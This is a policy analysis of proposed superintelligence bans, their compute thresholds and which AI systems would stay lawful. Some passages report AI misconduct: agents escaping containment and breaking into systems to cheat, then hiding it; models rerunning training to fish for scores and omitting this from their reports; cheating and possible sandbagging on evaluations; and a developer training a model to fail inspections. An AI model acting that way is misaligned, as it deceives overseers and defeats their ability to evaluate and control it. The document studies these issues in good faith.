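A model that speeds up researchers may still be unable to replace them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which models had to carry out a whole research project alone. Human researchers had recently published Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper, to invent a method that would improve on an older one by as much as the published method did. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access.

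Neither model came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. After Epoch adjusted for training time and left out gains that came from breaking the task's rules, 15% remained, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably learned about the published method during training. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding it. Fable 5.1 tried the same thing but stopped after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle.

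The two case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* support the same conclusion. In each, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without help, but the human researchers behind the papers rejected both results.

These results weaken the claim that current models can automate AI research, if "automate" means doing the whole job. The evidence is limited because Epoch used only one published method as its target, and a large laboratory can use far more than 3,000 processor hours on a problem. But Bot Mutiny reports that METR reached a similar view from inside Anthropic. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

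The two sets of findings are compatible, because an AI that can't finish a project alone can still save hundreds of researchers a lot of time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in the lines of code each engineer contributed per day, but cautions that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Under the bill, it would be enough for a model to greatly accelerate the work, even if Epoch had proved that no model could automate any of it. A prosecutor could also argue that "automate" covers single steps, and cite the engineering that agents now do unaided.

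### Hacking and deception

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that, by its sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies have already developed. In a September press release, the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of precursor traits.

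A press release can't prove what a model can do, and Epoch's results suggest that the remark about research was overstated. The remark about hacking is much better supported. Axios reported that in the Hugging Face incident, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and broke into the company's systems to find answers for their assignment. Schlangen's conclusion therefore holds for at least some frontier models, even if a court rejects his point about research.

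There is also evidence of deception. The OpenAI agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged in messages to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. In Epoch's experiment, Sol and Fable 5 both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, a company could cite the experiment as evidence that its model lacks the research trait, but the same experiment would weaken any claim that the model doesn't deceive.

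### The supporters' reply

Supporters can accept most of Schlangen's reading and answer that the bill is meant to stop such models. When they announced it, Casar described current AI models as "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled", and Sanders called it irresponsible to let companies make them even more advanced. Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill aims to slow AI development dramatically. On this view, the law should cover a model that can hack its way out of a test, even if people already use it.

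This is a good reply to the charge that the sponsors overlooked today's AI, but it supports the pause better than the ban. Sanders objected to making the products more advanced, and the pause would prevent that without a ban. The ban would also remove existing versions, and the sponsors would lose their simplest message, that they oppose superintelligence and not AI in general.

In their early summary, Sanders and Casar would have the new agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as "subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorized cyberattacks", so a company might be able to retrain a model instead of deleting it. But some of these capabilities would be hard to remove without weakening useful ones. Fixing a flaw in a program and exploiting it both start with finding it, so a model that could no longer hack might also be a worse programmer.

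The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy also defends the bill. According to a small online petition, Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, he argues that laws often regulate categories that need expert interpretation, and that proof of superintelligence may come too late to act on. This addresses the concern that the definition of superintelligence is too vague, but Schlangen's main objection is that the list of traits covers too much even where its meaning is clear.

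### A shorter bill

Casar's "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would avoid part of this dispute and would probably leave most public chatbots alone. He said such self-improvement could not "go unabated" until people had better control of the situation. But Ben Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, asks what would count as AI-driven self-improvement, and the work of METR and Epoch suggests opposite answers. If the law covered only AI that could complete research projects alone, it would apply to none of the models in Epoch's experiment and might take effect too late. If a large speed-up in research were enough, Anthropic might be in breach as soon as the law took effect.

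Congress could adopt the threshold from Anthropic's safety policy. That threshold measures a company's rate of progress instead of a model's abilities, so nobody would have to withdraw a chatbot because of what it might do in a laboratory. But a change of pace shows up only after months of data, and by then a fast-moving company could be well past the limit. A regulator would also have to separate AI's contribution from the contribution of good human ideas, and METR could only guess at that split even with access to Anthropic's records. At the least, officials would need to see what Anthropic redacted. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

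### What tests can establish

Any law based on abilities needs tests, and the leading models are outgrowing existing ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. One reason is saturation. Once models score close to full marks, a test can't measure further improvement. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate, and Benzinga reported that the company had become less confident in its conclusions as a result.

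A model may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two checks for this on GPT-5. METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, although the review found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions meant to show that the results weren't misleading. METR expected extending this approach to more capable models to take considerable work.

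The first check works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and the second only if the developer is honest. A ban would give developers a reason to lie, because a company that answered truthfully could lose its model. Volkswagen had less reason to cheat when it sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI developer could similarly train a model to fail at the listed abilities whenever a task looked like an inspection.

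Even an honest test shows only what a model did with the tools and computing power the testers gave it. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimated that AI companies use roughly 10,000 times as much computing power with their own models as the public does. The figure is loose, but a regulator who tested a model on an ordinary customer's budget could badly underestimate what its developer can do with it. Customers may also discover abilities after release by connecting a model to new software or running many copies together.

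The phrase "can easily be modified", in the September summary's definition of superintelligence, is meant to deal with this, but it raises the question of who must find the modification easy and what resources it may take. Rewriting a model's instructions takes minutes, while retraining published weights takes some expertise and hardware. Epoch tried one very easy change when it gave Fable 5 the text of the paper describing the human method. Fable 5 still didn't match the original result, which suggests that it could not easily be given the ability.

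But a failed attempt doesn't show that a better one would also fail. If someone found an easy modification a month after release, the model could become illegal even though its developer had changed nothing. Congress could reduce that risk by setting a maximum cost for an "easy" modification and judging the developer by what a competent tester could have achieved at the time of release. The tester would have to be independent, because a developer has little reason to search hard for a change that would make its own model illegal.

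## Can a limit on training compute separate the two?

Before training a model, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will take but not what it will be able to do. This is the main reason people who want to stop superintelligence keep writing limits in FLOP. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the MIRI treaty, chose compute for this reason, although they would rather limit models by ability. Whether a compute limit can separate superintelligence from other AI depends on how closely compute tracks ability.

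### Estimating a training run

OpenAI researchers popularised a simple estimate in 2020:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Predicting the next token takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

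Meta's Llama 3 models of 2024 are convenient examples, because Meta trained a small one and a large one on about 15 trillion tokens each:

- With 8 billion parameters, C = 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.
- With 70 billion parameters, C = 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The formula has to be applied carefully to models that use only some of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting 37 billion parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is close to the 3 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues cite and below the threshold for the pause in S. 5493. Counting all 671 billion gives 6 × 10^25, well above the threshold. A law therefore has to count the operations a computer actually performs, as the treaty does. The treaty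 also uses whichever way of counting gives the higher total, so developers can't lower their count by calculating with shorter, less precise numbers.

Compute is also easier to police than most aspects of software, because only a few companies can make the chips that large training runs need. Nvidia designs most of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print them. The usual unit of compute is Nvidia's H100 chip. Under the treaty paper's optimistic assumptions, an H100 does about 10^15 useful operations a second. At that speed, a single chip would need two centuries to train the larger Llama model, and a thousand chips would need about ten weeks.

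### What the treaty would require

Scher and colleagues present their treaty as an example of what the prohibition in the October 2025 statement could look like in practice. The United States and China would lead it, and either could veto its technical body's decisions. They argue for a treaty over a national ban partly because, if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

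The rules for new models depend on the size of the training run:

- Up to 10^22 FLOP, anyone could train a model without reporting it.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to hand over its code, data and compute estimate in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training would be illegal.

Existing models get a separate limit. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models exceeded 10^24 FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to stop people from using those models, but they think governments could prevent large modifications. They would therefore cap any further training of an existing model at 10^23 FLOP. By the 6ND estimate, this would let a company train a 70-billion-parameter model on another 240 billion tokens, which is plenty for adapting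 it to legal work or customer service but less than 2% of its original training data.

In the monitored band, developers could use only methods on the treaty's whitelist. The list would keep new techniques out of medium-sized training runs, and an unfamiliar technique in a developer's code would be evidence of illegal research. Inspectors could also ask for copies of the unfinished model and halt the run if its abilities or behaviour worried them.

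A second set of rules covers chips. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or other chips with the same total speed, would have to keep them at a declared and monitored site. The limit applies to chips in one place and to chips on a fast network. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. That many chips could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all clusters above the limit. Big data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do.

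Finding the chips is the difficult part. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a site with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and think fewer than 100 would be hard to find. But at the speed they assume, 1,000 hidden chips would pass 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, and 100 would do it in about four months. To compensate, the treaty provides for tracking new chips from the factory, asylum for whistleblowers, and up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country.

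Inspectors would check that the chips at declared sites were running existing models and not training new ones. One way is to connect the chips with slow cables, since with 2025 methods, training a model needs far more traffic between chips than running one does. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors couldn't determine.

The treaty also allows exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the head of the technical body considers safe. An exempted project could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or could expect approval if it fell in the monitored band. These exemptions are important for narrow AI, but they are discretionary, and either the American or the Chinese government could block one. Someone would also have to decide whether a proposed "medical" model was really a general-purpose model with medical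 training, so narrow AI would still have to be defined once a company asked for an exemption.

### Thresholds from 10^22 to 10^27

Legislators and campaigners have put their limits at very different places:

| Threshold (FLOP) | Rule | Effect above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI treaty | Advance approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 | European Commission guidelines | Counts as general-purpose if it also has certain kinds of output |
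| 10^23 | MIRI treaty | Ban on further training of existing models |
| 10^24 | MIRI treaty | Ban on training new models |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Presumption of "systemic risk", with extra safety duties |
| 10^25 | S. 5493 | Pause, then a charter requirement |
| 10^26 | S. 2938 | Compulsory government testing |
| 10^27 | Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* | Ban |

The thresholds have different legal effects. The EU's 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption that a developer can try to rebut, and a developer above it may keep training and selling its model. S. 5493 uses the same number to stop work altogether, according to Stan. The testing bill, S. 2938, has a higher threshold. Legisletter notes that it counts integer as well as floating-point operations, which prevents developers from avoiding the threshold by training with integers.

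The largest disagreement is between Aguirre and MIRI. Both want to prevent superintelligence, but Aguirre's ban starts at a thousand times as much compute as MIRI's. The gap mostly reflects different safety margins, since neither can say how much compute would make a system dangerous. Aguirre also relies less on the cap on training compute, because his tiered rules cover systems below it and he would limit how fast a system may run.

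### Protein models and chatbots on one scale

Training compute isn't a good substitute for generality, because some biology models took a lot of it to train but can't hold a conversation or draft a contract. ESM3, which EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, designs proteins. Evo 2, which the nonprofit Arc Institute released in 2025, works with DNA, predicting the effects of mutations and writing new genetic sequences.

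| Model | What it works with | Training compute (FLOP) | A new model of this size under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein shapes | About 3 × 10^21 | Free |
| Evo 2, small version | DNA | About 1 × 10^23 | Needs approval |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Text and code | 7.2 × 10^23 | Needs approval |
| ESM3, largest version | Proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | Illegal without an exemption |
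| Evo 2, large version | DNA | About 2.2 × 10^24 | Illegal without an exemption |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Text and code | About 4 × 10^24 | Illegal |
| gpt-oss-120B | Text and code | About 5 × 10^24 | Illegal |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | Text and code | 6.3 × 10^24 | Illegal |
| GPT-4 | Text, code and images | About 2 × 10^25 | Illegal |

The ESM3 figure comes from its developers, the figures for AlphaFold 2 and GPT-4 are estimates by Epoch AI, and those for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B come from Scher and colleagues. The large version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so the 6ND formula gives 6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12), or about 2.2 × 10^24.

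No compute threshold separates the general models on this list from the specialised ones. The small Llama model can translate, summarise and write simple programs, but it took less compute to train than ESM3 or the large Evo 2, so a limit low enough to cover every general model would also cover both of those biology models. Compute is also a poor measure of scientific value. AlphaFold 2 earned its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, with less than a three-hundredth of the compute of ESM3. Under the treaty, a biologist could reproduce AlphaFold 2 without permission, but a successor to ESM3 would need an exemption.

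The 10^25 FLOP threshold in S. 5493 has the opposite weakness. The pause would affect none of the biology models, as the bill's sponsors would want, but it would also leave out DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's best public model in mathematics and programming when it came out in January 2025. Gpt-oss-120B, whose weights OpenAI released that August, can write software and use tools. A company could train new models with this much compute throughout the pause, unless the bill's separate ban on precursor traits applied to them.

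None of these models is a superintelligence. A training limit of 10^25 floating-point operations would stop both a superintelligence and GPT-4, which came out in 2023 and has long since been overtaken, because both would take more compute than the limit allows. Training compute is a better guide to which systems might be the most capable of their generation than to what any of them can do.

### How long a threshold lasts

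A fixed limit also loses its meaning over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Ho and colleagues studied language models published between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold each year. Scher and colleagues rely on this figure. The time it takes for a threshold to become out of date follows from

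years = log(fall) ÷ log(yearly rate).

For a tenfold fall at a threefold yearly rate, that is log 10 ÷ log 3, or about 2.1 years. What takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^24 in about two years. The estimate is uncertain, though. Ho and colleagues put the time for the required compute to halve at eight months, with a 95% confidence interval from five to fourteen, which makes a large difference to how long a law would last:

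| Time for required compute to halve | Fall in one year | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 3.9 years |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 2.2 years |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 1.4 years |

Gpt-oss-120B, released in August 2025, took about five times the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP to train. If the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling threefold a year, a developer could train an equally good model within the limit by early 2027. Matching a 10^26 FLOP model, the largest class in 2025, within the limit would take about four years.

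To keep the same level of control, governments would have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips just as fast, from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one in the third year. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if this trend continued. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

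The threefold rate may already be an underestimate. It is based on data that end in 2023 and on how well models predict text, so it leaves out most of what developers have since gained by refining models and letting them reason for longer. Cotra's arithmetic gives a rough way to update it. If METR's main estimate for Anthropic is right, better methods are now arriving 2.8 times as fast as before. The threefold yearly fall would become about 22-fold (3^2.8), and the tenfold fall would take nine months instead of two years.

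That number shouldn't go into a statute. It combines one company's internal data with a simple model, and competitors can't use methods that Anthropic keeps secret. But it suggests that a threshold left unchanged for two years could be badly out of date. The treaty lets its technical body lower the thresholds as methods improve. If the pause in S. 5493 lasted a couple of years, the models just below its threshold at the end could be considerably better than those just below it at the start.

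### Better models without a bigger training run

Some improvements add very little to training compute. In January 2025, DeepSeek published several small models that it had made by further training other companies' models on about 800,000 worked examples, most of them written by R1. This technique, called distillation, passes on some of a large model's skill to a smaller one. The largest one based on Alibaba's Qwen family had 32 billion parameters and was much better at mathematics than the model it started from. Even if each example had been 10,000 tokens long and the model had gone through all of them three times, the further training would have taken less than 5 × 10^21 FLOP, half of what the treaty lets anyone use without telling a regulator.

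The treaty defines a training run broadly, to include fine-tuning, learning from trial and error, and large searches for the best settings. A developer therefore couldn't escape the limit by calling its training something else. But the treaty counts the operations that adjust a model's parameters, and it's unclear whether that includes the computation a large older model uses to write training examples for a new one. If it doesn't, a developer with a powerful old model could keep much of the computation out of the total.

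Inference, or running a trained model, is a bigger gap in a limit on training compute. It takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 70-billion-parameter model uses roughly 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. If its developer lets it write 100,000 tokens of reasoning first, the answer takes about a hundred times as much compute and may be much better, but the model's training compute stays the same. Prompting, which means giving a model better instructions, changes no parameters either, so it falls outside the treaty's list of controlled methods.

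Scher and colleagues recognize this problem and cite OpenAI's first reasoning models as an early sign that ability may come to depend less on large training runs. They say an agreement would work if governments adopted it soon but might not if they waited. They left inference mostly unrestricted because, as of August 2025, they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by being run.

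That judgement now looks weaker. If METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic, models already in use can help to build their successors, and the treaty would let companies keep running those models. According to the paper itself, once a model can automate a substantial part of AI development, governments have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which requires more intrusive monitoring. An inspector can tell training from inference by the traffic between chips, but might have to read a model's conversations to tell whether it is designing a training method or helping a student with an essay.

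Aguirre's proposal partly addresses this by capping inference at 10^20 operations a second for a single system. About 100,000 H100s running at full speed would reach that cap, so it would stop only enormous systems. A smaller system could still do important AI research, but more slowly.

### Why the treaty limits research

Because better methods can do the work of more chips, Scher and colleagues would restrict research too. The treaty covers four kinds:

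- ways of training general-purpose AI that would make it much more capable or much cheaper
- ways of spreading a training run over many small sites, or otherwise getting around the compute limits
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The technical body would classify this research as either controlled, meaning researchers could continue it under supervision, or banned. Governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, publishing or teaching banned research. Work on a specific application, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or a robot that does one job, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

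They argue that the ordinary yearly fall in compute needs would make any fixed limit useless, though governments could at least see it coming. A sudden breakthrough would give them less warning. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. They also argue that somebody might find a quite different approach that needed few chips from the start. People learn from far less data than language models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods are possible.

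There is a strong case for restricting research, since a limit on compute alone would slow AI down for only a few years. But the research rules would be the hardest part of the treaty to keep narrow. A new way to train models on less data would help a hospital with few patient records as much as a company building a general-purpose model. The restrictions on chips don't distinguish between narrow and general AI, since a more efficient chip runs a tumour detector and a chatbot equally well.

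Enforcement would depend on monitoring people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They propose interviews, checks on where former AI researchers now work, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. They accept that a few people working on an unusual approach with ordinary computers could go undetected. American courts might also object to a ban on publishing. The closest precedent is the rule that information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule was constitutional.

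Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They answer the objection that the monitoring would help authoritarian governments by arguing that superintelligence would help them far more, because a handful of people at one company might control it. That comparison depends on their forecast about superintelligence being right. A government could misuse a register of AI researchers in the first year of the treaty, whether or not superintelligence was ever close.

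### The objection that it reaches too far

The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, but it would also prohibit training another GPT-4. Its limit is one-twentieth of the compute used to train that model, and well below what DeepSeek used for a free chatbot. Someone who signed the 2025 statement believing it would leave ordinary AI alone could reasonably feel misled if it were carried out this way.

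Scher and colleagues don't deny that the limit is low, but they argue that nobody knows how much compute it would take to produce a dangerous system. In their view, everybody may die if the limit is too high, while a limit that is too low would only deprive people of some useful models for a while. A low limit also leaves a margin for the better methods that researchers will have found by the time governments sign an agreement. They note that arms treaties have set limits below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

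The paper adds that the treaty would take away less than one might expect from its compute limit, because it restricts new training and leaves existing models running. The naval comparison makes the treaty look mild, since nobody would have to scrap GPT-4 or any other model. Still, the paper acknowledges that the treaty would give up beneficial AI capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. It expects the halt to last decades if necessary.

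This is a good argument for some safety margin, but it doesn't show that the margin should be this wide. Scher and colleagues start from a 10% chance of human extinction, which they describe as a common expert estimate, and consider any risk near that level unacceptable. Someone who thinks the chance is far lower, or who expects clear warning signs before a model becomes dangerous, has reason to prefer a higher limit that governments could lower later. Scher and colleagues respond to the point about warning signs by arguing that no one can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, so the model might already exist by the time the signs were clear.

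The treaty is also meant to prevent more than its title suggests. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, because such a system could lead quickly to superintelligence. That aim makes a limit below the 2025 frontier easier to defend. But the treaty would then deliberately prohibit AGI and, as a side effect, stop most attempts to build a better general-purpose model.

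## Which AI systems would stay lawful, and what would be given up?

Most narrow AI would stay lawful under all the main proposals. They differ over biology models, and they differ most over products built on general-purpose models, which include nearly every chatbot and coding assistant in use.

The table applies five proposals to eleven kinds of system as they stood in December 2026. It covers only whether people could keep using a system that already exists. "Licensed" means somebody would have to register the system or get approval for it, and "unclear" means a lawyer could reasonably argue either side. The entries for S. 5493 assume Congress passes the whole bill, including the ban on precursors.

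| System | 2025 statement, read literally | S. 5493 | UK draft bill | MIRI treaty | Aguirre's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Speech transcription | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Hospital image reader | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Licensed |
| Self-driving car | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Licensed |
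| Weather model | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Protein-structure predictor (AlphaFold 2) | Permitted | Unclear | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Large biology model (Evo 2) | Permitted | Unclear | Permitted | Permitted | Licensed |
| School tutor built on a leading general-purpose model | Permitted | Banned | Unclear | Permitted | Licensed |
| Coding agent | Permitted | Banned | Unclear | Permitted | Unclear |
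| Open-weight model already downloaded | Permitted | Unclear | Unclear | Permitted | Unclear |
| Unreleased model that does AI research | Unclear | Banned | Licensed | Unclear | Banned |

### The words that decide the doubtful cases

The school tutor's legal status under S. 5493 depends on what counts as a "system". According to Reason, the bill would ban possessing or deploying any system that displays one of the listed traits. The tutoring company could argue that its system is the whole app, which refuses to discuss anything except fractions and so displays no skill at hacking. That argument might keep the company out of court, but the tutor would still stop working, because the model behind the app is also a system. Once the AI company that owns the model deleted it, the app would have nothing to run on.

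Roll Call also lists the capacity of a system to modify its own functions as a trait. A court would probably take "functions" to mean the jobs a program can do. A dictation program that adapts to each speaker's accent changes itself slightly, but it still only transcribes, so it would probably lack this trait. A coding agent can write itself a new tool, or rewrite the file that holds its standing instructions, and then do a job it couldn't do before. It would probably have the trait even if it were no good at finding security flaws.

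Whether the two biology models would stay lawful depends on how much help with designing a weapon counts as "uplift". AlphaFold 2 could show a chemist whether an altered toxin would keep its shape. That is a small part of making a weapon, and laboratories could already find this out before AlphaFold existed, so its owners would have a good defence.

Evo 2 is a harder case because it writes new genetic sequences. Its developers left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data so that it would be bad at designing them. But in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), Samuel King and colleagues trained Evo models further on viruses that infect bacteria and used them to write complete viral genomes. Sixteen of the designs produced working viruses. Doctors hope to use such viruses against infections that antibiotics no longer cure, but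 a prosecutor could cite the experiment as evidence that an Evo model can help design a germ.

Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model "possesses" it, so the model's legality under S. 5493 depends on whether it has a listed trait. The hardest trait to rule out is the capacity to deceive humans. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, from August 2025, is probably too far behind the leading models to accelerate AI research greatly, but it can write a convincing lie. Unless a court read "deceive" narrowly, everybody with a copy would have to delete it. Even then, somebody who uses the model to summarise emails is unlikely to go to prison, because the criminal penalties require at least recklessness.

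Aguirre's scheme also leaves the same owner in doubt, because it regulates training and release, and this model's developer finished both more than a year ago. The table's other entries for his scheme depend on how many of three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) count as "strong" in each system. A self-driving car has strong autonomy, and if it crashes less often than human drivers, it is arguably very intelligent at its one task. That makes two strong properties, so the table marks it as licensed. The image reader and the large biology model are each strong in only one property, but both are risky enough that a regulator would probably want to approve them before release.

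A coding agent is strong in all three, so its developer would have to guarantee that people could control it. Aguirre doubts that anyone can guarantee this for general-purpose models as companies now make them. Coding agents would stay lawful only if a regulator accepted less than certainty as a "guarantee". The table marks the AI-research model as banned because Aguirre also called for a halt to recursive self-improvement in September 2026.

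The AI-research model is again doubtful, and it is the only doubtful entry under the 2025 statement. "Development" of superintelligence might include running a model whose job is to help build it. On thezvi's reading, running the model would count only if the work had a substantial chance of leading directly to superintelligence. A company using the model to tidy up its training code could say that its work had no such chance.

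The MIRI treaty has the strictest training limits of the five, but it permits almost everything in its column because it lets existing models keep running. The owner of the AI-research model could also keep running it, but not for the kinds of research the treaty bans, which may be most of what the owner built it for.

The British entries are the least certain. A model that speeds up AI research is the clearest example of a precursor, so under ControlAI's draft a company would probably need permission to keep using it. An ordinary chatbot or coding agent might also count as a precursor, and the draft's word "restrict" leaves open how much the system's owner could still do with it.

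### Running, updating and replacing

A product can stay lawful and still go out of date. To keep it current, a company needs to be allowed to update the system, either by training it a little more or by changing the software around it. Eventually it also needs to be allowed to train a better one. The proposals with the most detailed limits, S. 5493 and the MIRI treaty, treat these two activities quite differently:

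| System | S. 5493: update | S. 5493: better successor | Treaty: update | Treaty: better successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine, speech transcription, weather model | Permitted | Permitted below 10^25 FLOP | Permitted up to 10^23 | Free up to 10^22, then licensed up to 10^24 |
| Hospital image reader, self-driving car | Permitted | Permitted below 10^25 | Permitted up to 10^23 | The same, with exemptions for larger models |
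| Protein-structure predictor | Unclear | Unclear | Permitted up to 10^23 | Free up to 10^22, then licensed up to 10^24 |
| Large biology model | Unclear | Unclear | Permitted up to 10^23 | Banned without an exemption |
| School tutor, coding agent, AI-research model | Banned | Banned | Permitted up to 10^23 | Banned |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Unclear | Unclear | Permitted up to 10^23 | Banned above 10^24 |
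| General-purpose model above 10^25 with no listed trait | Paused, then licensed | Paused, then licensed | Permitted up to 10^23 | Banned |

The last row may be empty, since the leading models probably all have at least one trait. That row matters if Congress keeps the pause but drops or narrows the ban on precursors.

Suppose the treaty is in force and the fractions tutor runs on a model with 70 billion parameters. The tutoring company could rewrite its lessons, redesign the screen and improve the model's instructions as often as it liked. It could train the model further as well. If it had 100,000 recorded lessons of about 10,000 tokens each, that would make a billion tokens, and going through them once would take

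C = 6 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

This is less than half of one per cent of what the treaty allows for further training, so the tutor would probably get better for the first few years.

The tutor would improve only as far as its underlying model allowed. If the model often misread pupils' diagrams, more thinking time might not fix that, since Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text. The company could add a separate program that only reads diagrams, because a small, narrow program would be lawful. But if the model also failed to work out why a particular pupil kept making the same mistake, no such program would help, because that takes general reasoning. Companies usually fix this kind of problem by switching to the next year's model. Under the treaty there would be no new model to switch to, so the tutor could still be making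 the same poor diagnoses in 2036.

The same applies to safety. If pupils found a reliable way to make the tutor ignore its instructions, the developer could try to train the model to resist it, but could not replace the model with one designed from the start to resist such tricks. Running costs would also fall more slowly, because the treaty restricts research on more efficient chips.

The pause in S. 5493 has nearly the opposite effect on general-purpose models with no listed trait. Above 10^25 operations, it would probably stop even the small update with recorded lessons. Below that limit, developers could both update and replace models, so the tutoring company would have a reason to switch to a smaller one. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a new model just under the limit after a two-year pause would match one that needs nine times the limit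 today. The pause would immediately affect a company that needs the best available coding agent, but pupils might hardly notice it.

After the pause, how updates are treated would depend on the new department. Sanders and Casar's summary mentions "model review processes". If every update counted as a new release, companies that revise their chatbots every few weeks would have to wait for a review each time, even to fix a safety problem.

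The US Food and Drug Administration has already dealt with this difficulty for medical devices. Under its 2024 guidance, the maker of an AI device, such as a hospital image reader, can describe its planned changes when it applies for approval. If the agency accepts the plan, the maker can retrain the device as planned without applying again. A Department of Artificial Intelligence could do the same for routine updates to general-purpose models. The plans would be harder to write, though, because extra training can change abilities that the developer wasn't trying to change.

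Narrow systems would mostly keep all three permissions, but the treaty would not leave them entirely alone. Google DeepMind trained its weather model GraphCast for about four weeks on 32 chips, each capable of at most 2.75 × 10^14 operations a second. At half that speed, the total comes to

32 × (1.4 × 10^14) × (2.4 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

GraphCast is therefore at the point where the treaty's monitoring begins. A slightly larger weather model would need the inspectors' approval, and one a hundred times larger would need an exemption. Its developers would have a good case for one, since nobody thinks a weather model could turn into a superintelligence.

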